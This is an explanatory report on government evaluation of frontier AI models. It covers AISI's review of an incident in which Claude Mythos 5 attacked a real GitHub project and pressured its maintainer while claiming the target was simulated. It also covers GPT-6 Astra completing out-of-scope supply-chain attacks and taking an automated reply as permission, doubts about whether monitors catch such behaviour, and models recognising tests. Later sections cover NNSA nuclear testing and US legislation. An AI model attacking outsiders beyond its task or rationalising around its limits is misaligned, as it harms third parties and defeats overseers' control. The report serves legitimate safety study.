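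Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by writing that the maintainer was simulated. It inferred this, for example, from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of argument for this conclusion that they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested. Because less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, the researchers don't think a lack of ability explains them. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they had no access to the details of that training. They also rely on what the models wrote about themselves, which may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

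Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point and counted how often each model began the attack on the GitHub project. Mythos 5 did so in 83% of replays and three other models did so in 0 to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

### Where the two accounts differ

The problem was more widespread in AISI's replays than in Anthropic's figures, which make Mythos 5 look like an exception. Six of the seven models AISI tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not, possibly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

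The starting point may explain much of this difference. AISI's replays began after Mythos 5 had prepared the malicious code, whereas Anthropic measured how often a model would start the attack. A model that would rarely start such an attack might still finish one that another model had set up. If so, testers should be careful about letting one model take over another's unfinished work.

The two organizations also differ on whether a monitor would catch this behavior. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged it immediately. Järviniemi and colleagues worry that a model's bad arguments could persuade a monitor too. They cite Anthropic's earlier finding that one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in Anthropic's own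 incident. Both claims may be true, since they concern different incidents and perhaps different monitors. But Anthropic missed breaches in its own tests for weeks or months, so it would need to show that its monitoring now works.

Anthropic and AISI also differ in emphasis, though neither denies its own part in the incident. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. It later pointed out that the model "had been deliberately given internet access" in this test. AISI had covered its own security failings in August, so its October study sets them aside and concentrates on the model's behavior.

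Kumari describes the two studies as a joint review, but AISI calls Anthropic's analysis independent. AISI and Anthropic did share findings while they worked, and a few researchers on each side could read unredacted transcripts. Since both were involved in the incident they were investigating, a third party would be better placed to divide the blame. AISI has been giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

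### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated attacks

AISI also built simulated hacking challenges, in which no action could reach a real system, to measure how often models would carry out such an attack in new situations. On September 28, it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with the cyber classifiers off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on a target outside its task in 29.2% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the task to a list of local parts of the test environment, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

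Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission first. AISI's automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This behavior is hard to interpret because of the reply AISI chose, and a clear refusal would have better tested whether Astra obeys.

The October study covered eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason models gave when they stopped short. The figures for Astra and Sol differ slightly from September's.

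| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
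| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the zero for Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, and a more capable model with the same tendencies might get past them. Among OpenAI's three models, the stronger ones attacked more often.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but AISI can't tell whether they are better behaved or better at recognizing a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which was true. It may have attacked because it believed that no one could get hurt, in which case its 32% attack rate overstates how often it would attack on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating attacks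 in simulations as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated when they were real.

### What AISI changed

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On October 1, AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, and could now resume most testing. It described this as the first phase of the work.

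First, AISI now requires a justification for giving a model internet access, which used to be the default on the cyber ranges. In July, AISI was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the tests designed to bring out the most dangerous behavior had the loosest limits on agents' network access.

AISI also began monitoring evaluations as they run, which its August report said should make it possible to flag or block actions outside the task. It reconsidered how it designs tests, too. Designers are to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, to limit in advance what the model could reach, and to check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

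These changes match the causes that AISI identified, and they prioritize containment over instructions. The replays support that priority, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit prohibition. The changes also resemble the conditions that Anthropic set in August for every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, which, as worded, include AISI. AISI is a government body but has no regulator of its own to set safety rules, so it is less odd than it may seem for a company whose products it tests to set them.

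### What a sealed test leaves out

Sealing a test protects outsiders but makes the results harder to apply to the real world. Because the July incident involved real people and the real internet, AISI saw a model try to manipulate real people for the first time. Mythos 5 would probably have behaved much the same in a convincing simulation, but AISI would have had more trouble telling whether the model was ignoring real danger or had correctly recognized the simulation. This is likely to get harder, because newer OpenAI models recognize simulations more often than older ones do.

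AISI's next major test, published on December 1, ran without internet access. Its new range, Zero Energy, simulates the well-defended network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Unlike most ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research part of the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

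Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that another configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. The test therefore shows what the models could do from partly inside the network, but provides little evidence about whether they could have gotten in from outside. A faulty prompt had contributed to attacks on strangers in July, whereas the December error, with the internet off, only made the results harder to interpret. Testers will keep making mistakes, so this difference is a strong argument for sealing the range by default.

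The December results also have limits unrelated to the internet. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to respond to alerts, no real users, no cloud services and none of the outdated systems that most organizations accumulate. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization or evade a capable security team. AISI could address some of these limits without reopening internet access, for example by hiring people to defend the range. That would also test whether a security team notices the attacker in time, as CBEST does with banks.

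Other gaps are harder to fill. A model that needs to download tools can get them from a local copy of the public software libraries, but OpenAI's agents used a shared software service to exchange messages and escape. And a simulated maintainer can't show how a real one would respond to pressure from several invented colleagues. Researchers could test that on volunteers, with people reading each message before it goes out. This would be slow and expensive, but everyone involved would have consented.

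### A public institute as holder

AISI's main advantage over a developer is that it can compare rival companies' models. It tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with their classifiers off and read the reasoning behind their actions. Neither company is likely to give the other such access. Without the comparison, Anthropic could have called the July attack a peculiarity of one model, and OpenAI would have had little reason to look for the same behavior in Astra.

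AISI also has no launch date to meet. Former prime minister Rishi Sunak, who created it, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework." But AISI has its own interests. The British government promotes it as a leader in AI safety and wants good relations with American developers, and AISI may lose access to their next models if it embarrasses them. There is no public sign that these interests have softened its findings. AISI published its unflattering results about Astra three days after Kelly reported that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold their new models.

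Being part of the government helps AISI turn its results into defenses. In 2024, AISI argued that state-run evaluators are uniquely placed to bring national security information into their tests. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised British organizations to revisit their risk assessments. They may not have long to do so, because AISI estimated in July that recent downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If that gap holds, a downloadable model could match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027.

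The July incident shows that public ownership doesn't make a tester good at containment. AISI could call on government security experts, had published guidelines on sandboxing and was under no commercial pressure to hurry, but it left its agents free to attack strangers for three days. It responded faster than OpenAI, though, which first saw parts of its own problem in May and didn't shut down the agents until July.

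AISI's dependence on developers is harder to fix than its security. A British law could require companies to submit their models to AISI before selling them in Britain. Such a law would probably have done little to get AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone outside the United States. A company facing a British order that conflicted with a request from the US government might also stop selling in Britain. A treaty or standing agreement with the US government would give AISI more reliable access than a domestic law, though it would still depend on both governments keeping to it.

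AISI mostly tests models rather than the defenses of particular organizations. One exception came in early July, when its engineers used frontier models to search AISI's own research platform for configuration errors. They owned the system and could fix what they found. Offering hospitals or power companies the same service would take far more than 100 people and would bring attacker models close to live systems. Developers' voluntary agreements with AISI would also have to allow it, and a company that trusts AISI to measure its model may not want the model used against a hospital.

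## Classified nuclear tests at the US Department of Energy

AISI could tell Anthropic exactly what Mythos 5 had done on GitHub, but someone testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons can't be that open. The tester has to know a weapons secret to judge whether the model's answer gives it away, and US law forbids sharing that secret with the developer. In 2024, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude under these conditions.

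### Why the testers can't share the answers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects a category of secrets called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's glossary entry *Restricted Data*, the category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy.

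Government information usually becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone works it out, even from public sources. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson describe two cases from the 1970s in *AI “Born Secret”?*. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work. In 1979 a court issued a preliminary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to publish an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The writer had used interviews and public material, but the government argued that the danger lay in combining ideas that nobody had published together. Language models also combine public material, far faster than a person can.

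The penalties for passing on Restricted Data depend on who does it and why. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, a government employee or contractor who knowingly gives it to an unauthorized person faces a fine of up to $12,500. Under another page of the Code, anyone who passes it on with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison for ten years, or for life if they intend such injury.

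Even sharing a marked answer sheet could break the rule. If Claude proposes two ways to solve a weapons design problem and an NNSA scientist marks one as correct, Anthropic's staff would learn from the mark which one works. Giving a few Anthropic employees security clearance would only partly solve this, because they could read the results but couldn't use what they learned in a filter that colleagues without clearance also worked on.

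### How NNSA tested Claude

NNSA staff began attacking Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could use it to help develop weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot program due to run until February 2025. The model ran in a top secret computing environment, and Anthropic prepared it for government use with help from Amazon Web Services. Anthropic believed no frontier model had run in such an environment before.

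An isolated classified system can't send secret questions to a developer's ordinary API, so a copy of Claude's weights presumably ran inside it. In its public accounts of the work, Anthropic does not say who controlled that copy. Anthropic kept its own copies of the weights and the right to sell and change the model. NNSA ran the tests, chose the questions and saw the answers, so it had at least a share of the three powers of custody other than holding the weights.

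Anthropic also didn't say whether NNSA tested a helpful-only version. If the testers had only the ordinary Claude, refusals could have hidden some of the model's knowledge, as they did in FAR.AI's tests.

Neither organization published the findings. Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations that could run their own tests.

### From questions to a filter

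After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a low enough classification level for Anthropic's staff to read it, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*.

Anthropic turned the list into a safety classifier. To test it, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. Artificial prompts allowed testing without NNSA revealing secrets or Anthropic handing over users' conversations. An Anthropic spokesperson gave privacy as the reason, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a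 new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It had labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures reveal the makeup of the test. With no false alarms, every error was a missed concerning prompt, so 5.2% of the concerning prompts must equal 3.8% of all prompts:

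share of concerning prompts = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were concerning and about 81 were benign. The classifier missed 11 of the concerning prompts. It raised no false alarms, but with so few benign prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, at the 95% confidence level.

A low false-alarm rate matters because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations about nuclear topics are dangerous (an invented number) and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in ten would be correct, and Anthropic would need another way to tell which ones.

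The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations about the news. A second tool, which summarizes flagged conversations in groups, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's red team, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test, because nobody wrote those prompts to evaluate the classifier. But Anthropic didn't report how many of these prompts there were or the detection rate on real traffic.

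### What outsiders have to take on trust

The public doesn't know whether Claude ever produced Restricted Data. The indicators and prompts are also unpublished, so outside researchers can't repeat the test or add harder questions. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it measured the final rates on new prompts or on ones it had already used to refine the classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company used artificial prompts for both training and testing. If it used the same prompts for both, the classifier would probably do worse on unfamiliar questions.

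NNSA checked the labels and had no AI product to sell, which makes the result more credible than a developer's claim alone. But NNSA had also helped design the classifier, so it was partly checking its own work. A team from another national laboratory, with security clearance but no role in the design, could test the classifier with new prompts and publish only the detection and false-alarm rates, which would reveal almost nothing about weapons.

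Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubts that there was much to test. According to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she considers the project security theater, because a model is only as good as its training data and the classifier is pointless if Claude never saw nuclear secrets. Her objection has force if a model only repeats what it has read, but it is weaker if the model can reason about physics, since Phillips had never seen the secrets either. NNSA tested which kind of model Claude was in 2024, but it can't publish an example that would settle the argument.

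Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters. Outsiders may still learn little. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* releases material only after experts have reviewed it, because a publication about AI and nuclear threats could help someone build a weapon.

### Dividing the model from the questions

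The arrangement lets a developer improve its product without learning the secrets behind the improvement. The developer keeps its model, the state keeps its test questions, and they share a filter or a verdict. This works for nuclear weapons because a developer can block a dangerous conversation without knowing exactly why it is dangerous.

Chemical weapons are a good candidate for the same treatment. Government scientists know which details of a production method matter most, and they could give developers indicators that cover those details without singling them out. A biological version would be harder. Much more of the dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary medical research, so vague indicators would block more legitimate work. Tests of hacking ability could return only a verdict, as the classified benchmark for covered frontier models does.

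Filters don't help with a model that anyone can download, so the only useful test result would be a verdict on whether to publish it. Zhang and Henderson think that the weights could be "born secret" if they contain nuclear information that the public could extract. No court has decided this, but if one agreed, a developer could learn from a failed test that its own model file was Restricted Data, which its engineers had no right to share. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a testing process, since private conversations with officials may suit a few large companies but not the smaller ones that will follow.

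The arrangement would fail for a live test of a hospital network. If an attacker model gets in through an old server with a shared password, the hospital's technicians need to know which server and which password. They have no clearance, and being told only that the network is weak would not help them fix it. An agency could sometimes turn a classified finding into an ordinary instruction, such as to install an update, without saying how it found the problem. But the technicians would want to repeat the attack to check that the repair worked. CBEST divides its results the opposite way, leaving the technical details with the bank instead of the regulator.

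The same problem affects tests of widely used software, where the volunteers who maintain a program have to read the finding before they can fix the flaw. Keeping the questions secret is generally workable when the developer fixes the problem by blocking the model's answers, but defenders who have to repair their own systems need the details.

Either side can also end the arrangement. In February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, PBS reports in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that an NNSA spokesperson then said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts and uses of the company's technology. The dispute wasn't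 about the nuclear tests, but it put them at risk, and the spokesperson didn't say what would happen to them.

NNSA has meanwhile become better equipped to run commercial AI alongside classified data. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for Secret and Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services, the first it has authorized for such data across the whole agency. NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said the same day that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI and can't accept purchases that take five to seven years, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Testers face a similar problem, because a nuclear test of a model is of little use if the developer has already replaced that model.

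### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed making the department's tests compulsory. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced on September 29, 2025, would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for advanced AI. The program would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to companies that substantially modify such systems.

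These developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the program needs, which may include a system's code, training data, weights and design details. A developer that didn't comply could not legally deploy the system, whether by selling access or by publishing the weights. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million per day, with no stated maximum.

The department would run classified tests with red teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals. It would look for signs that a system could escape human control, deceive its operators, help foreign enemies build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks found. Independent outsiders would also carry out classified assessments where feasible.

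Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as forcing developers to submit their models for testing before release, but the text doesn't require a model to pass. A developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could still deploy the model, unless Congress later gave the department power to stop it. The department would recommend permanent rules within 360 days and update them every year. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

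As of June 2026, the bill's latest action was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Should the state hold copies?

A state that holds a model's weights doesn't depend on the developer's continued cooperation to test it. Britain's AISI, for example, could not test Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic wasn't offering it outside the United States. With the weights, the Department of Energy could also examine the model's internals and fine-tune it for attack, which would reveal more than only asking it questions. If the test questions are secret, a copy of the weights has to run on a classified system. The department has decades of experience guarding such systems, and its laboratories employ people who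 can judge the answers.

However, the nuclear tests show that the department doesn't need to keep a copy to do this. Anthropic agreed to let Claude run in a top secret environment, though no law required it to. A compulsory program could require the same kind of temporary access and have both sides confirm afterward that the copy was deleted. The bill would allow this, since it says only that the requested material "may include" weights. But it would also allow the department to collect and keep the weights of every leading American model.

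A collection like that would be an exceptional target for spies, because a thief who broke into the department could get every developer's models instead of just one company's. The bill has no rules for storing, protecting or returning the weights, and it provides no new money for security. The department's experience with secrets reduces this risk, but weights, unlike a document in a safe, have to be loaded onto many computers to be tested.

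The government could also use the copies for other purposes. The bill ties requests for material to the testing program's needs but does not explicitly limit what the department or other agencies may do with the material afterward. This concern is realistic after the dispute of February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic could refuse because the Pentagon needed its permission. A refusal would have much less effect if another department already had the weights. The government would be even more tempted to use an attacker model that the Energy Department had fine-tuned for its tests.

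Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objects to the program itself. The bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers, but the blog argues that requiring them to supply information, under threat of large fines, amounts to regulation and would certainly lead to more. The sponsors probably hope it will, since the bill calls for recommendations on licensing. FedScoop contrasted the proposal with Trump's move away from his predecessor's safety-centered policy.

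The stronger objections are to the missing limits, not to compulsory testing. Congress could require the department to test weights on isolated computers, forbid any use outside the program, and set a date for deleting each copy. An outside inspector could check that the department complied. The department could no longer reexamine old models whenever it liked, but it could ask the developer for them again, and the $1 million daily fine would give the developer a good reason to agree.

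## The NSA and the executive order of June 2026

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make the Department of Energy the government's main tester of advanced AI, but President Trump chose the National Security Agency (NSA) to judge models' hacking ability. Under an executive order he signed on June 2, 2026, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough for the government to ask for before release. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, helps protect the government's most sensitive networks and breaks into other countries' networks. It would know how to use an attacker model, which is the main argument both for and against giving it one.

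### The civilian center

Before the order, developers took their new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The center signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

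By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings with help from the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, as ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports. The center had these arrangements before the NSA took over the leading role.

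The US center for AI safety had little money or stable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, receives. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, other staff have left too, and the head of NIST is now also the center's acting director.

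A budget that small also limits the center's computing power. The $400,000 worth of model access that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack would be 4% of the center's annual budget, and a tester that can't afford long runs may underestimate an attacker. Developers could give the center free access, as OpenAI did for METR.

Congress could make the center's position more secure. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At present, an administration can reshape the center as it likes. The current administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

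### Section 3 of the order

Most of Executive Order 14409 is about protecting government networks. Section 3, the part about testing models, is less than a page long in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order first requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability within 60 days. They must also set the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that score, after consulting CISA and White House officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a company may never learn how its model did.

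The same agencies then have to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

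An earlier draft of the order set the period at 90 days. Trump called off its signing hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said companies could now comply without delaying their releases. The final order says "up to" 30 days, so a developer could offer less. Even the full 30 days contain only about 21 business days, barely more than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues consider the minimum for outside testing.

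The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but sets no standard for any of them. For example, it doesn't limit how many people may run a model or say when the government must delete a copy. The requirement about use could matter most, because it could forbid the NSA from using a model lent for testing against a foreign network. The order leaves the terms of that requirement to the framework.

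The order also doesn't say whether developers should hand over weights or only a login, or whether the model should come without its safeguards. If the model refuses requests, the NSA's tests would mostly measure refusals, as the hospital's test did.

Developers can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners, which gives the government a say in who else may run a restricted model. Otherwise, a developer would decide this alone. Elsewhere, the order says that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help accessing cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

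The section also cannot be used to require licensing or approval of new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* repeats this point and describes the benchmark as one against which "industry may assess their models."

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that only part of the arrangement is voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote, as Breaking Defense reports. He is right about released models, which the NSA could test like any other customer, but the agency generally needs the developer's help to test an unreleased one. The label carries no penalty under the order. Developers may still feel pressure to cooperate, because the administration has shown it will use other powers against them. Ten days after Trump signed the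 order, the administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models.

### The August framework

On August 3 the White House said that the framework was finished, but it did not publish the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said only that the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A few days earlier, companies still didn't know how the review would work, which models it would cover or whether it would really be voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The White House did not publicly answer these questions in its announcement. The framework was still unpublished on September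 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The government also hasn't said which companies take part. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that he described many conversations with developers but didn't name any or say whether one had given the agency an unreleased model. In June the White House pressed Meta to join the voluntary reviews that OpenAI, Google and others had already joined, according to *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026). Those companies may also have joined the August framework, but whether they did isn't public.

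The White House accord of September 29 is a separate agreement, and its signatories are known. At a meeting on December 3, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Neither commitment requires a company to show the NSA a model.

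The table compares the NSA's program with the civilian center's agreements.

| | Civilian center | Program under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Known participants | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | None named |
| Subject of the tests | National security risks, including hacking | Hacking ability |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
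| Safeguards on the model | Often reduced | Not specified in the order |
| Results | Some published, until 2026 | Classified, shared with developers "as appropriate" |

Defense One points out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the developer's service, which the developer can cut off. It might instead run the model inside a government system, where the developer would probably see little of how the agency used it. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 during the June dispute over foreign users, so at least some of its access could be interrupted from outside.

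The program leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. One possible reason is that the framework gives the government and trusted partners a head start, and a developer that plans to publish its weights may not want a staged release. But a warning before release is most valuable for these models, which is why OpenAI trained gpt-oss for attack before publishing it. Under the August framework, a developer with a similar model is not invited to have the NSA check its conclusions.

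### Mythos on classified systems

A test reported in June showed why the government wants these models. US intelligence agencies and Anthropic had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems. An official told the Associated Press that the model identified some vulnerabilities within hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

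Senator Mark Warner had described the result more dramatically at a hearing on June 11, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

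The two accounts differ in how far the model got and how many systems it affected. A tester who finds a flaw may still have to turn it into a working attack and get past other defenses before anyone notices. Warner's account was secondhand and the official spoke anonymously, so neither account is strong evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) emphasizes that this was a red-team exercise, not a breach by outsiders.

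The cautious account is the better one to rely on until somebody publishes more. It leaves out how many systems Mythos examined, whether the staff defending them noticed, and whether Mythos started from inside them. The starting point matters a great deal because classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so an outside attacker would first have to get in. But even on this account, an AI model quickly found flaws in systems that the government has strong reasons to protect well.

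This tested the defenses of the agencies that run those systems, as well as the model. The agencies could learn which weaknesses to repair, and few organizations outside the intelligence agencies could have carried out the test for them.

### What the NSA can do that others can't

The NSA's staff have security clearances, and its facilities are built to protect secrets. A private contractor or AISI could attack a copy of a military network only if the US government gave it the network's details, and the copy would then also be a secret that had to be protected from theft.

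The agency also watches foreign hackers at work. Irregular and CBEST's intelligence companies base their scenarios on past attacks they know about, but the NSA can include methods that no victim has yet reported. It can tell whether a model has found a new way to break into networks or only repeated what China's or Russia's hackers already do. Without that comparison, it is hard to judge how much danger a new model would add. Senator Ted Budd, who wants the civilian center to keep its role, calls the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" in a letter to the White House.

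Secrecy can also improve a benchmark. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with the civilian center, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so governments need their own. Scale kept its test data away from the models for this reason, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A classified benchmark is even harder for developers to train on, and it can include real weaknesses that no public test should contain.

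Clearances and guarded buildings don't remove every risk. EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool, leaked in 2017. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, warns that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. A secure building also would not have changed how AISI's agents behaved in July. An agent that strays from its task on an isolated military network can't reach strangers on the internet, but it may reach other military systems.

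### The agency that also attacks

The NSA already uses versions of Mythos experimentally, current and former officials told the *New York Times*. According to Defense One's summary of that report, the agency is using Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and is evaluating how well the model identifies weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

The second use is at least preparation for offense. It may be legal, and finding ways into foreign networks is part of the NSA's job. But the agency then holds one model for two purposes, and the June order doesn't require it to keep them separate. In its briefing, the Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the review period to probe new models for both "offensive and defensive cyber applications." A developer that offers a model so that the government can warn hospitals may also be giving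 the NSA a month to learn how to attack with it.

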